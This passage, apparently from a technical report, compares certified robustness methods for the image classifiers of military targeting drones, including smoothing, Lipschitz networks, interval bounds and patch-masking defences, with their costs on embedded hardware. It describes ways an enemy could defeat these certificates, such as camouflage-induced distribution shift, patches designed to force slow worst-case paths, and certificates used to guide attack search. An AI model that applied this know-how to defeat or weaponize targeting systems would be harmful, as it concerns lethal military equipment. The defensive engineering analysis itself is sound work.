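RRISE and ProxC both assume that the clean images in the field come from the same source as the calibration images. In a war, this assumption can fail for many reasons. The developer might have calibrated on summer photographs from a test range, while the drone flies over snow or smoke, or encounters a vehicle type that entered service last month. The ranking argument that justifies the threshold or offset then no longer holds, but the threshold or offset stays the same and the output doesn't show that anything is wrong.

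Suppose 20% of the images in the field come from unfamiliar conditions and the rest match the calibration set. In the worst case, all of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the familiar ones would lead to false approvals, for a total rate of 24%.

Randomized smoothing doesn't have this weakness. In fog, the base network may recognise few noisy copies, so the vote is close and the device abstains. The device therefore certifies fewer images, but the chance of a false certificate on any one of them is still at most α, because the only randomness in the guarantee comes from noise the device generates. The certified answer may be wrong, as it can be in clear weather, but it is stable within the radius.

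An enemy can also cause the shift. ProxC assumes the attacker can perturb an image but cannot choose which clean scenes occur. In the field, the enemy chooses where to park its vehicles and what to cover them with. If it discovers that the proxy is unreliable for trucks under camouflage nets, it can put nets over all its trucks, and a limit on pixel perturbations does not prevent this.

Errors can cluster even without a shift. The frames of one approach show the same object under the same light, so if the proxy wrongly accepts one frame, it is likely to accept the next ones too. A guaranteed error rate of 5% is therefore compatible with one bad frame in twenty on every flight, but also with one flight in twenty on which every frame is bad.

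Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest recalibrating with recent unlabelled images when conditions change. For 200 images, the full certificate takes 400,000 passes, or about seven minutes at the desktop speed above, so a vehicle-mounted server could recalibrate before a mission and send each drone a single new number. But the images have to be free of enemy perturbations and typical of what the drones will see. The first drones sent into new conditions would have no such images.

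### Using the estimate to choose where to sample

The fallback version accepts the images that the surrogate approves and runs votes on those it rejects. A designer who needs a pointwise guarantee could instead run the full certificate only on images that the surrogate rates highly, so that real votes support every certificate. Selecting images this way doesn't affect α, because the device draws new noise afterwards. It also needs no calibration, and a poor surrogate or a change of season would waste votes without making any certificate less reliable.

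Such a filter would suit a drone that needs one identification per approach. The drone could run a surrogate on each of the 450 frames in a 15-second approach, pick a promising frame, and use 1,100 passes for a pilot sample and a capped vote. If the surrogate is as small as SqueezeNet, the total is 1,550 passes, or about half a second of processor time on the Jetson for thumbnail images. An enemy who fooled the surrogate could make the drone pick bad frames and abstain, but could not raise any frame's chance of a false certificate above α.

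## Networks that can be certified in about one run

A Lipschitz-bounded network limits how fast its scores can change as the image changes. Its certificate takes one forward pass, has no failure probability and holds on every image, including one that an enemy has altered. A surrogate only estimates how a vote would turn out, so it needs calibration images or real votes to support the estimate. Interval bound propagation, another method, follows a range of possible values through the network and takes about as much computation as two passes. With either method, the developer has to design or train the network for certification from the start.

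### From a score margin to a radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest one. It has a Lipschitz bound of L if moving the input by an ℓ2 distance d never moves the list of scores by more than L × d. Write m for the margin, the winner's lead over the runner-up. The certified radius is then

R = m / (√2 L).

Suppose that "tank" leads "truck" by 0.3 and that L is 1. The smallest change in the scores that produces a tie lowers "tank" by 0.15 and raises "truck" by 0.15. This change has a length of √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, and because L is 1, the image has to change by at least as much. The certified radius is therefore 0.21, which is the lead of 0.3 divided by √2. It covers a change of 54 grey levels in a single pixel value, or about a seventh of a level in every value of a 224 by 224 colour image.

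The device already computes the scores to choose an answer, so the certificate adds one subtraction and one division. It also takes the same time on every image, so an enemy cannot prolong it.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, explains why the formula is of little use with an ordinary network. Almost any network without attention layers has some Lipschitz bound, and multiplying the bounds of its layers gives a valid bound for the whole network. But if each of ten layers can double the size of a change in its input, the product is 1,024, and a margin of 0.3 certifies a radius of only 0.0002. A large margin is not enough by itself either. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network certified a radius of about 0.24.

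Randomized smoothing relies on the same principle. Brau and colleagues show that Φ⁻¹(p), which is used to calculate the smoothing radius, has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ for any base network, because the bound comes from the noise.

### Layers that cannot amplify a change

Designers usually keep the bound of every layer at or below 1, so that the product stays at or below 1 however deep the network is. For a convolution or any other linear layer, the bound is the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen an input. If a layer can at most triple an input's length, dividing its weights by 3 lowers the bound to 1.

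However, this also shrinks every other direction by a factor of three, and after many layers little of the margin is left. Many designs therefore use orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The common ReLU activation can also shrink the margin, because it discards part of the signal by replacing negative values with zero. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs and preserves length.

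Several methods aim to keep the weights within the limit. One adds a penalty during training, which pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Others use a formula that converts unrestricted parameters into weights that are always within the limit. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduced one such formula, AOL, which divides each column of weights by the square root of that column's total overlap with all the columns, itself included. The newest approach changes the training algorithm so that every update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

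A bound of 1 makes the certificates valid, but their radii may be close to zero if training ignores the margin. Developers therefore use a loss function that penalizes margins below √2 × L × r, where r is the radius they want. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a network with a tight bound can't give every image a large margin. Their loss function puts less weight on images that already have a comfortable margin, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

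### What the device has to run

Some of these designs need extra computation only during training, while others need it on every frame. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) analyses seven of them, using networks of 1.5 to 100 million parameters. It separates computation on the weights from computation on the image. The weights no longer change after training, so the developer can transform them once and store the result, leaving the device only the computation on the image. The table adds two newer designs, BRO and LipNeXt.

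| Layer design | What the device runs for each layer | Computation compared with an ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|
| AOL, BCOP | One ordinary convolution with stored weights | The same |
| CPL, SLL | Two convolutions with an activation between them | About twice |
| SOC | A series of repeated convolutions, cut off after 12 terms | About 12 times |
| Cayley, LOT, BRO | A Fourier transform, a multiplication at each frequency, and the inverse transform | Similar in theory, but with complex numbers |
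| LipNeXt | Two matrix multiplications and a shift of some channels by one position | No ordinary convolution needed |

AOL and BCOP suit small hardware best because, after training, their convolutions work like any others, so a drone can run them with the same chip and software tools as an uncertified network.

SOC can't be reduced to one stored convolution, since the device has to apply the same small kernel repeatedly. A developer could shorten the series to the five terms that Prach and colleagues list for training, but Lai and colleagues warn that cutting it short can push a layer's bound above 1. With the kernel scaled to a norm of 1, five terms leave an error of at most 1%. Over 20 layers the bound could then reach 1.22, so the developer would have to cut every radius by 18%. That may be worthwhile for less than half the computation, provided that the developer makes the correction.

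The Fourier designs need a lot of storage because each frequency has its own matrix. On a feature map of 16 by 16 positions, a stored Cayley or LOT layer holds about 28 times as many numbers as an ordinary 3-by-3 convolution. Turning the layer back into a convolution doesn't help, because the kernel would be as large as the image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) point out in *LipNeXt* that complex arithmetic also makes poor use of chips built for low-precision numbers. BRO needs less storage because it builds its matrices from narrower ones, but it still needs the Fourier transforms.

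All of these designs exclude standard attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz bound. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A developer whose target-recognition model is a transformer would have to replace it to use one of these designs, but could keep it and use smoothing after retraining it on noisy images.

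### Size and accuracy of the newest networks

In the ImageNet comparison by Zargarbashi and colleagues, the single-pass network, from a 2023 paper, certified 35.0% at a radius of 0.14, while smoothing certified 56.1%. The network's figure matches that of LiResNet in the table below. Later networks have overtaken LiResNet.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
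| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, trained with extra synthetic images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The gap to smoothing has therefore narrowed from 21 percentage points to 15, and it is about the same at larger radii. At a radius of 1.0, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, against 37% for Cohen and colleagues' smoothing in 2019, and its accuracy on unattacked images falls to 41.0%. These comparisons involve different architectures and training data, so they don't isolate the effect of the method.

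Training on synthetic images can improve a network without making it enormous. BRONet trained this way comes within half a point of the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size. A drone designer should prefer the smaller network, since the extra images add work only during training. But shrinking LipNeXt would lower its certified accuracy. In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1.0, Hu and colleagues certified 30.0% of images with a billion-parameter LipNeXt, 26.2% with one a quarter the size, and 22.9% with one a sixteenth the size.

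On thumbnail-sized images, the accuracy gap between single-pass networks and smoothing has largely closed. At a radius of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, a 68-million-parameter BRONet trained with synthetic images certifies 67.4% of images, and a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 68.6%. The single smoothed network of Horváth and colleagues certified 66.0% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.25, using about 3,000 runs per image. Part of the difference comes from the extra training images, which might also help smoothing. Still, for a target that fills only a few dozen pixels, a single pass can now match a respectable smoothing result.

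It is less clear why large photographs remain difficult. A classifier can meet the bound without losing accuracy, at least with two classes. Replacing any two-class classifier's score with the distance from the image to the decision boundary, counted as negative on one side, gives the same answers and a Lipschitz bound of 1. So the difficulty is in finding such a function with the available layers and training images. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. A military developer with a few thousand pictures of an enemy vehicle would probably struggle more than these benchmarks suggest.

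### When the bound is wrong

Every radius depends on L, so an error in L affects all of them. The power method, a common way to estimate the spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. If the developer stops it early, L is too small and every certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues also describe how Tobler and colleagues formally verified a certifier and found exploitable flaws in the reference software for an earlier one. In one demonstration, the flawed software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that distance.

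Low-precision training adds a further risk. LipNeXt's guarantee assumes that its matrices are exactly orthogonal, but Hu and colleagues train it in a 16-bit format. The larger versions have 64 matrices, two in each of 32 blocks, so if each stretched its input by 0.1% more than assumed, the true bound would be 1.07 instead of 1. A developer can correct for this before delivery by computing an upper limit for each stored matrix and using the product of these limits as the bound L. The device would then divide by a slightly larger number, with no extra computation per frame.

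A correct bound can also help an enemy who captures the drone. In *Position*, which has a co-author from Australia's defence research agency, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can use certificates to guide their search, because a certificate shows where no adversarial example can lie. They recommend giving certificates only to trusted users. This restriction is hard to enforce when the radius follows directly from the scores and one stored number.

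### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation suits the ℓ∞ measure, in which an attacker may change every pixel by up to r. The device represents each pixel as an interval with a centre c and a half-width w, and computes the corresponding intervals for every neuron. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the rules are

new centre = W c + b, new half-width = |W| w,

where |W| contains the same weights without their minus signs. Suppose that two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3, each uncertain by 0.02, and that a neuron computes 2 × the first − 3 × the second + 0.2. Its centre is 0.3 and its half-width is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, so its value lies between 0.2 and 0.4. For a ReLU, the device simply applies the function to both ends of the interval.

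After the last layer, the image is certified if the lowest possible score of the winning class is above the highest possible score of every other class. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications instead of one, so certification takes about twice as much computation as a plain run, which gives an answer without a certificate. Each run checks only one radius, which is a limitation compared with a Lipschitz bound. To find the largest radius it can certify, the device would have to repeat the computation with different half-widths, but a drone with a fixed required radius doesn't need to do this.

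Interval bounds are often far too loose because they ignore how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons copy a pixel with a value of 0.5 ± 0.1 and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always zero, but the interval rules give a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final intervals overlap so much that nothing can be certified.

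Certified training reduces the problem by including the intervals in the loss function. For each training image, the developer computes the score intervals and trains the network on the worst combination, which is the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for all the others. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. A network trained on smaller intervals than it must cover usually has more freedom to fit the images, but the simple rules may then fail to certify it, in which case the developer needs a tighter, slower method. The intervals can also include the rounding errors of a quantized network.

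Plain interval methods need two passes per image, which is manageable, so their loose bounds are a more likely obstacle than their use of time and memory. The constraint on training also leaves the network less capacity for recognising objects. Cullen and colleagues describe interval methods as too demanding in time and memory for complex networks or large images. That is a fair criticism of convex relaxation, a related method that replaces the intervals with tighter shapes.

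Lipschitz networks also offer some ℓ∞ protection. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt has 512 million parameters and is 92.7% accurate without attack. It certifies 55.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.42, which covers a change of up to 1.9 grey levels in every pixel value. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.14 covers less than a tenth of a grey level. A designer worried about small changes across a whole camera image would need either a small input or a network trained directly for ℓ∞.

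### Are certified networks larger or slower?

The number of parameters, which determines how much memory the weights take, is separate from the computation per layer and the number of runs per image. People often mix up these three quantities when they describe certified models as larger or slower than ordinary ones.

| Family | Parameters | Computation per layer | Runs for an answer | Runs for a certificate |
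|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | As in the base network | Ordinary | About 100 | 1,000 or more |
| Lipschitz network with stored convolutions | Often more | Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| Lipschitz network with SOC layers | Often more | About 12 times | 1 | 1 |
| Interval-trained network | No more by design | Twice, for the certificate only | 1 | 1 |

Smoothing is slower because it runs its base network many times, even though that network can be as small as SqueezeNet. Large size is mainly a trait of the Lipschitz networks with the best published results. ResNet-50, the network that Cohen and colleagues smoothed, has about 26 million parameters. BRONet has more than three times as many, and the biggest LipNeXt has about 80 times as many. The Lipschitz formula doesn't require this size, but designers add parameters to recover some of the accuracy lost to the constraint. A small Lipschitz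 network is just as certifiable, but fewer images reach a given radius.

More parameters don't necessarily mean more time, either. On the same machine with eight Nvidia H100 server cards, each training pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. BRONet was slower despite its smaller size because it uses Fourier transforms and complex numbers. A drone wouldn't have to do part of this extra work, because the transformed weights would already be stored.

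Hu and colleagues don't report how long their networks take to classify an image, but their training speed allows an estimate. The 2-billion-parameter network took 17.8 minutes to process about 1.28 million training images, or 6.7 milliseconds per image on each card. Forward passes usually account for about a third of training time, so classification probably takes roughly 2 milliseconds per image when the card processes many together.

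A drone's processor is much weaker. LipNeXt uses every weight once at each position of its internal grid. If that grid measures 14 by 14, a common size for such models, one pass of the largest version takes about 840 billion operations, about the same as 100 passes of ResNet-50. Its weights alone would take about 4 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, which is all the memory a Skynode S has. So this certified network is larger and slower than an ordinary classifier, even though it needs only one run. It would still need only a twentieth of the computation of a smoothing certificate that takes 2,000 passes of ResNet-50.

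A Lipschitz network is faster than smoothing as long as one of its passes takes less time than all the smoothing votes together. On the Jetson Orin Nano, one pass of ResNet-110 on a thumbnail takes 0.9 milliseconds. A Lipschitz network ten times as slow would need 9 milliseconds for an answer and its radius, well within the time of one video frame. A vote of 100 with ResNet-110 would need 92 milliseconds for an answer without a radius. Cullen and colleagues put the advantage of Lipschitz methods at up to an order of magnitude. The advantage could be much larger for a compact network with stored convolutions, compared with a smoothing certificate that needs 1,000 or more votes.

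### Exact verifiers as a laboratory tool

An exact verifier takes a trained network, an image and a radius, and searches for a change to the image within that radius that alters the network's answer. It either returns such a change or proves that none exists. The search is hard because each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and the verifier has to consider both cases whenever the permitted changes could switch the ReLU between them. Thirty such ReLUs allow about a billion combinations.

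Good verifiers discard most combinations early, but Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case every known method's run time rises steeply with network size. They rule out exact verification for real-time use on networks of interesting size, and consider even the faster approximate verifiers too slow. Run time also varies with the image, so a drone designer couldn't reserve a safe amount of time for verification. Exact verification is better suited to small networks, such as those built for aircraft collision avoidance, and to checks done before delivery.

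In the laboratory, a developer can wait for the search to finish and get a definite answer, which a failed Lipschitz or interval check cannot give. The developer can also measure the true radius by repeating the search and halving the range each time. Ten searches narrow the range to about a thousandth of its starting size.

The fielded device runs the same network once per frame, with no vote over repeated runs. The verifier's results for the tested images therefore also apply to the device, if its arithmetic matches the arithmetic assumed in the proof.

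## The cost of certified defences against adversarial patches

The certificates described so far assume a limit on the size of a change across the whole image. An adversarial patch, which is a pattern printed or painted on or near an object, isn't bound by that limit. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any value while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Certified defences against patches don't need random noise, but most still run the network dozens or hundreds of times per image.

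### Why a patch is the likelier attack

To add faint noise to a drone's whole camera image, an enemy would have to control every pixel the sensor records to within a few grey levels, from hundreds of metres away and in changing light. This is very hard without breaking into the drone's software. A patch is much easier, because the enemy can make one with a printer or paint. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) treats patches as a real-world threat for this reason.

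No useful ℓ2 or ℓ∞ certificate covers the usual benchmark patch, a square of 32 by 32 pixels that fills about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. The patch holds 3,072 colour values, and changing each by half its range gives an ℓ2 distance of 28. The largest ℓ2 radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results was 3.0, which is only enough to turn three pixels from black to white. A patch can also change a colour value by all 255 levels, the largest possible ℓ∞ distance.

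A patch certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer won't change if an image is altered only inside one square, wherever the square is and whatever it contains. The developer must choose the square's size in advance. The benchmark patch covers about 2% of the image. If the image shows 8 by 8 metres of ground, that patch is about 1.1 metres across, and an enemy could use a larger one. PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against the benchmark patch, 46.1% against a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, and 20.5% against one that fills a quarter of the image.

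### Masking the patch

PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with blank masks, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch. It works with any classifier. The default is 36 masks in a 6 by 6 grid, and for the benchmark patch each one measures 64 by 64 pixels. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer and stop.
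2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and run the classifier on the results.
3. If all 36 of those answers agree, return that answer. If they don't, discard the first mask's answer and try the next dissenting mask.
4. If no dissenting answer survives, return the majority answer.

The two-round masking procedure always returns the correct label if the classifier is right on the clean image under every possible pair of masks. One of the first-round masks hides the whole patch, so its answer is correct and the first round can't be unanimously wrong. A wrong answer in the minority fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch is in the minority, and all its second-round answers are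 correct, so the procedure returns the correct label. The argument involves no random sampling, so the certificate has no failure probability.

The number of passes depends on how much the model's predictions differ from mask to mask. The table again uses the road-sign pipeline's 9.73 milliseconds per pass as a rough estimate for a classifier on an AGX Orin.

| Case | Passes | Time | Distance flown at 120 km/h |
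|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 masks agree | 36 | 0.35 s | 12 m |
| One mask disagrees | 72 | 0.70 s | 23 m |
| Worst case, as published | 1,296 | 12.6 s | 420 m |
| Worst case, if the device never repeats a pair | 666 | 6.5 s | 216 m |

In the worst case, the model gives a different answer for each of the 36 masks, and the procedure runs a second round for 35 of them. Since the order of two masks doesn't matter, a device that stores its results needs to run the model on only 36 single masks and 630 pairs.

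### An attack takes the slow path

With these mask sizes, usually only one of the 36 masks hides the whole patch. If the patch fools the classifier under the other 35, the prediction under that one mask differs and the device has to run the second round, which at least doubles the time. A patch designed to split the predictions could increase the time much more. If 19 masks gave one label and 17 gave another, the published algorithm would take 648 passes. Nobody seems to have measured such an attack, but a designer who reserves time for the slowest case has to allow for it.

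Published run times are for clean images, so they don't show how long the defences take on attacked images. On a desktop RTX 2080 Ti card, PatchCleanser with 36 masks took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 17 for the undefended network. With four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, because with fewer masks, each must be larger and hides more of the object. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, also treats the number of masks as a computational budget.

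Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant, challenger masking, that suits a drone better. After the first round, it picks two masks with different answers, applies both together and runs the classifier once. If the result matches the second mask's answer, it eliminates the first mask; otherwise it eliminates the second. It repeats this until only one answer is left. Each extra pass eliminates one mask, so the total can't exceed 71 passes, or 0.7 seconds at the speed above. The certified accuracy is the same as before, because the mask that hides the patch is never eliminated on a certifiable image. Accuracy on clean images is slightly lower. The extra passes also have to run one after another, so the device can't batch them.

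A device that is allowed to withhold an answer can skip the second round. Minority Reports, an older defence, returns an answer only if the model's predictions agree under every mask, and otherwise raises an alarm. With PatchCleanser's masks, it takes 36 passes on every image. It certified 74.3% of ImageNet images, but the guarantee is weaker because an attacker can trigger the alarm at will.

### Certifying takes more passes than answering

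Before delivery, the developer certifies an image by running the classifier on it with every pair of masks, which takes 666 passes if all the answers are correct. The fielded device needs only 36 passes for most clean images. Running 666 passes per image is slow even on a server, so *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) used only 2,000 of 12,630 test images.

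The developer also needs the correct label for each test image. A drone in flight has no such label, but it can run the 666-pass check on the image it receives and treat agreement among all the answers as a runtime certificate. A patch that fools the classifier under some masks breaks this agreement, so the check mostly fails during an attack, even if PatchCleanser still returns the correct label. *MRCert* (2026) addresses how to certify images that already carry a patch.

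An enemy with a stencil can easily paint a second patch, and defending against two takes far more computation than defending against one. The first round has to use pairs of masks to hide both patches, which takes 630 passes even if all the predictions agree, or about six seconds at the speed above. Accuracy also falls. On 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

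### Voting over narrow strips

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, took the opposite approach and hid almost all of the image. Their method, derandomized smoothing, shows the network one narrow vertical strip at a time and takes a vote over all the strips. It resembles Gaussian smoothing but has no sampling error, because the strips are fixed.

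*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) used strips 19 pixels wide on ImageNet. A strip can start at any of the 224 columns, which makes 224 votes. A patch 32 pixels wide touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case it moves 50 votes from the winner to the runner-up, so the image is certified if the winner leads by more than 100. If 170 strips vote "tank" and 54 vote "truck", "tank" still wins by 120 to 104 after the worst possible patch. If the vote had been 160 to 64, "truck" could have won by 114 to 110.

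The same 224 passes produce both the answer and the certificate. An attack can't increase the number of passes, but it can prevent certification. If a patch moves 50 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 100. The attacked image still needs a lead of more than 100 to pass the check on the device, so the original lead must have been more than 200.

An ordinary convolutional network takes as long to process each strip as a full image, because it also processes the blank area. Smoothing ResNet-50 this way raised the time for 1,024 images from 0.67 to 149.5 seconds. A vision transformer avoids most of this work. It cuts the image into 196 small squares and processes them as a set, so it can leave out the hidden ones. A strip usually touches only 28 squares. Salman and colleagues' ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, took 31.5 seconds for the same number of images,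 33 times as long as without the defence. Using only every tenth strip cut this to 3.2 seconds.

The transformer also recognises narrow strips better. It certified 38.3% of images against the benchmark patch, compared with 18.3% for the smoothed ResNet-50, and using every tenth strip lowered the transformer's figure only to 36.9%. Its accuracy on clean images was 68.3% in the fastest version, against 81.8% for the undefended transformer. Salman and colleagues' description of its speed as close to that of a standard ResNet is true for a large ResNet, which took 3.1 seconds, but not for ResNet-50, which was almost five times as fast.

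### Masking inside the network

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to let developers choose a balance between speed and certified accuracy. It runs the first part of a network once and applies PatchCleanser's masks to the intermediate results, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask.

This wouldn't work in an ordinary transformer, because every square exchanges information with every other and the patch soon affects all of them. PatchCURE restricts the exchange to small groups, such as vertical strips 32 pixels wide. The benchmark patch can then corrupt at most two of the seven strips, so six masks cover every possibility. If the developer places the masks after the last transformer layer, each masked run uses only a small final classifier. Even a second round would then add very little time, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by triggering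 it.

The team timed clean ImageNet images on an RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card. Certified accuracy is for the benchmark patch.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchCURE, masks after the last layer | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, masks after layer 9 of 12 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
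| PatchCURE, slowest version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, faster version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, fastest version | 67.3% | 33.0% | 20.5 |

The fastest PatchCURE runs at almost the speed of the undefended network and loses about five points of accuracy on clean images. Its certified accuracy is 17 points below PatchCleanser's. Moving the masks to an earlier layer closes little of that gap. Even when the same strips are used and the masks are applied to the input image, certified accuracy rises only to 47.8%, while speed falls to a tenth. Most of the remaining gain comes from smaller masks, which need many more runs. For a drone, the fast version is clearly the better choice, although it also loses the most certified accuracy as patches get larger.

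In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the smoothed transformer took nine times as long as the undefended network, compared with about three times as long in tests by Salman and colleagues, who developed it. Salman and colleagues timed batches of 1,024 images, while Xiang and colleagues used batches of four, which is closer to what a drone does when it examines a single object.

### Newer defences and embedded hardware

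Later work has tried to make masking faster or more accurate. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use a single round in which at least k masks hide each possible patch. They report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. They also report that their method's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's grows with the square. Challenger masking already had that advantage, however, and a single round can still require many masks. By the formula in *CertMask*, the mask and patch sizes used above would require 98 masks for k = 2 and 196 for k = 4.

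If CertMask's masked copies of an image receive different labels and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label, on the assumption that it comes from the copies in which a mask hid the patch. An attacker who influences the labels of the other copies could try to make a wrong label appear exactly k times as well. A buyer should check how the proof rules this out.

Better training can improve the guarantee without adding passes on the device. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* found that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of traffic-sign images when it used a normally trained ResNet-50. Training the same network on masked images raised this to 60.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.4 points. Under real digital patches, the normally trained network did slightly worse with PatchCleanser than without it, because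 it misclassified the masked images. A developer who adds PatchCleanser to an existing target-recognition model should therefore expect to retrain the model.

There appear to be no measurements of certified patch defences on drone-sized computers. *PatchBlock* (2026) comes closest, with tests on a Jetson Orin and an Orin Nano, but it filters the image before classification and seems to offer no certificate. It reports only accuracy under particular attacks, one of which it tested on a laptop, where the filter raised a vision transformer's accuracy from zero to as much as 77.9%.

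Xiang and colleagues leave embedded devices to future work, but their operation counts allow a rough estimate. The fastest PatchCURE needs about as much computation as one pass of ViT-B, or roughly four times as much as one pass of ResNet-50. A larger Jetson might be fast enough to run it on every video frame. A Skynode S could finish at most two such passes per frame at its full rated speed, and in practice it probably could not finish even one.

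## Shrinking a certified model without losing its certificate

Small boards like the Skynode S are too slow to run most of these networks in their original form on every video frame. Developers usually fit a network to such a board by storing its numbers in fewer bits, removing some of its weights and compiling the result for the chip. Each step can change the function the network computes, and a certificate covers only the function the developer certified. The smaller network therefore needs its own certificate, even if it gives the same answer on every test image.

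*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which networks that had passed verification became vulnerable to attack after conversion to low-precision integers. A converted network can give every test image the same label as before and still be vulnerable, because a small error in the scores can bring the decision boundary closer to an image without changing its label.

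### Quantization and pruning

Quantization stores and computes a network in low-precision numbers, usually 8-bit integers. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, the device can store each one as a multiple of 1/127, so a weight of 0.3 becomes the integer 38, which stands for 0.2992. The processor multiplies and adds these integers, rescales the sum, rounds it to a whole number and clips it if it falls outside the permitted range. 8-bit weights take up a quarter of the memory of 32-bit ones, and integer circuits use less energy and chip area than floating-point circuits.

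Rounding errors from quantization build up from layer to layer. Quantizing a finished network is quick but often makes it somewhat less accurate. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which saves time only on a chip that can skip zeros. Structured pruning removes whole channels (the separate feature maps a layer produces) and leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary network.

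### Which certificates depend on the arithmetic

Randomized smoothing tolerates shrinking best, because any network can serve as the base network, including a quantized or pruned one. If the drone runs the vote itself, the votes come from the network on board, so the certificate automatically applies to that network. Only the certified accuracy and the test-image radii measured in the laboratory go out of date.

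A Lipschitz-bounded network is more sensitive. Rounded weights are harmless, because the developer can compute the bound L from the stored values. Rounded activations are harder to deal with. Two values on either side of a rounding boundary can be extremely close and still come out a full step apart, so no finite Lipschitz bound holds exactly. The developer has to subtract an allowance instead. If rounding moves the list of scores by an ℓ2 distance of at most E, the certified radius becomes

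R = m / (√2 L) − 2E / L,

where m is again the winner's lead. The error counts twice because it can affect both the image that the device receives and the altered image.

In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) expect this allowance to be very small in 32-bit arithmetic, because a Lipschitz network barely magnifies rounding errors. The allowance grows quickly at lower precision. The table assumes ten layers that each output 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a bound of L = 1, and rounding errors that add up in the worst possible way.

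| Format of the activations | Largest error per value | Allowance subtracted from the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.00000003 | 0.00003 |
| 16-bit integer | 0.000008 | 0.0085 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.00024 | 0.27 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.002 | 2.2 |

In practice, rounding errors partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this unless the developer tracks the errors more closely. By this crude estimate, 8-bit activations would invalidate every certificate at the usual radii for thumbnail images, and 16-bit floating point would invalidate many. A developer who quantizes a Lipschitz network like an ordinary one could lose the guarantee without seeing any drop in accuracy.

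### Smoothing with integers only

Standard smoothing adds Gaussian noise in floating-point numbers, which some low-power processors can't handle. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) uses a discrete version, adding to each pixel value a whole number h drawn with probability proportional to e^(−h²/2σ²). An 8-bit network labels the noisy copies and the device counts the votes. The device then looks up Φ⁻¹ in a stored table and returns the square of the certified radius, which avoids computing a square root.

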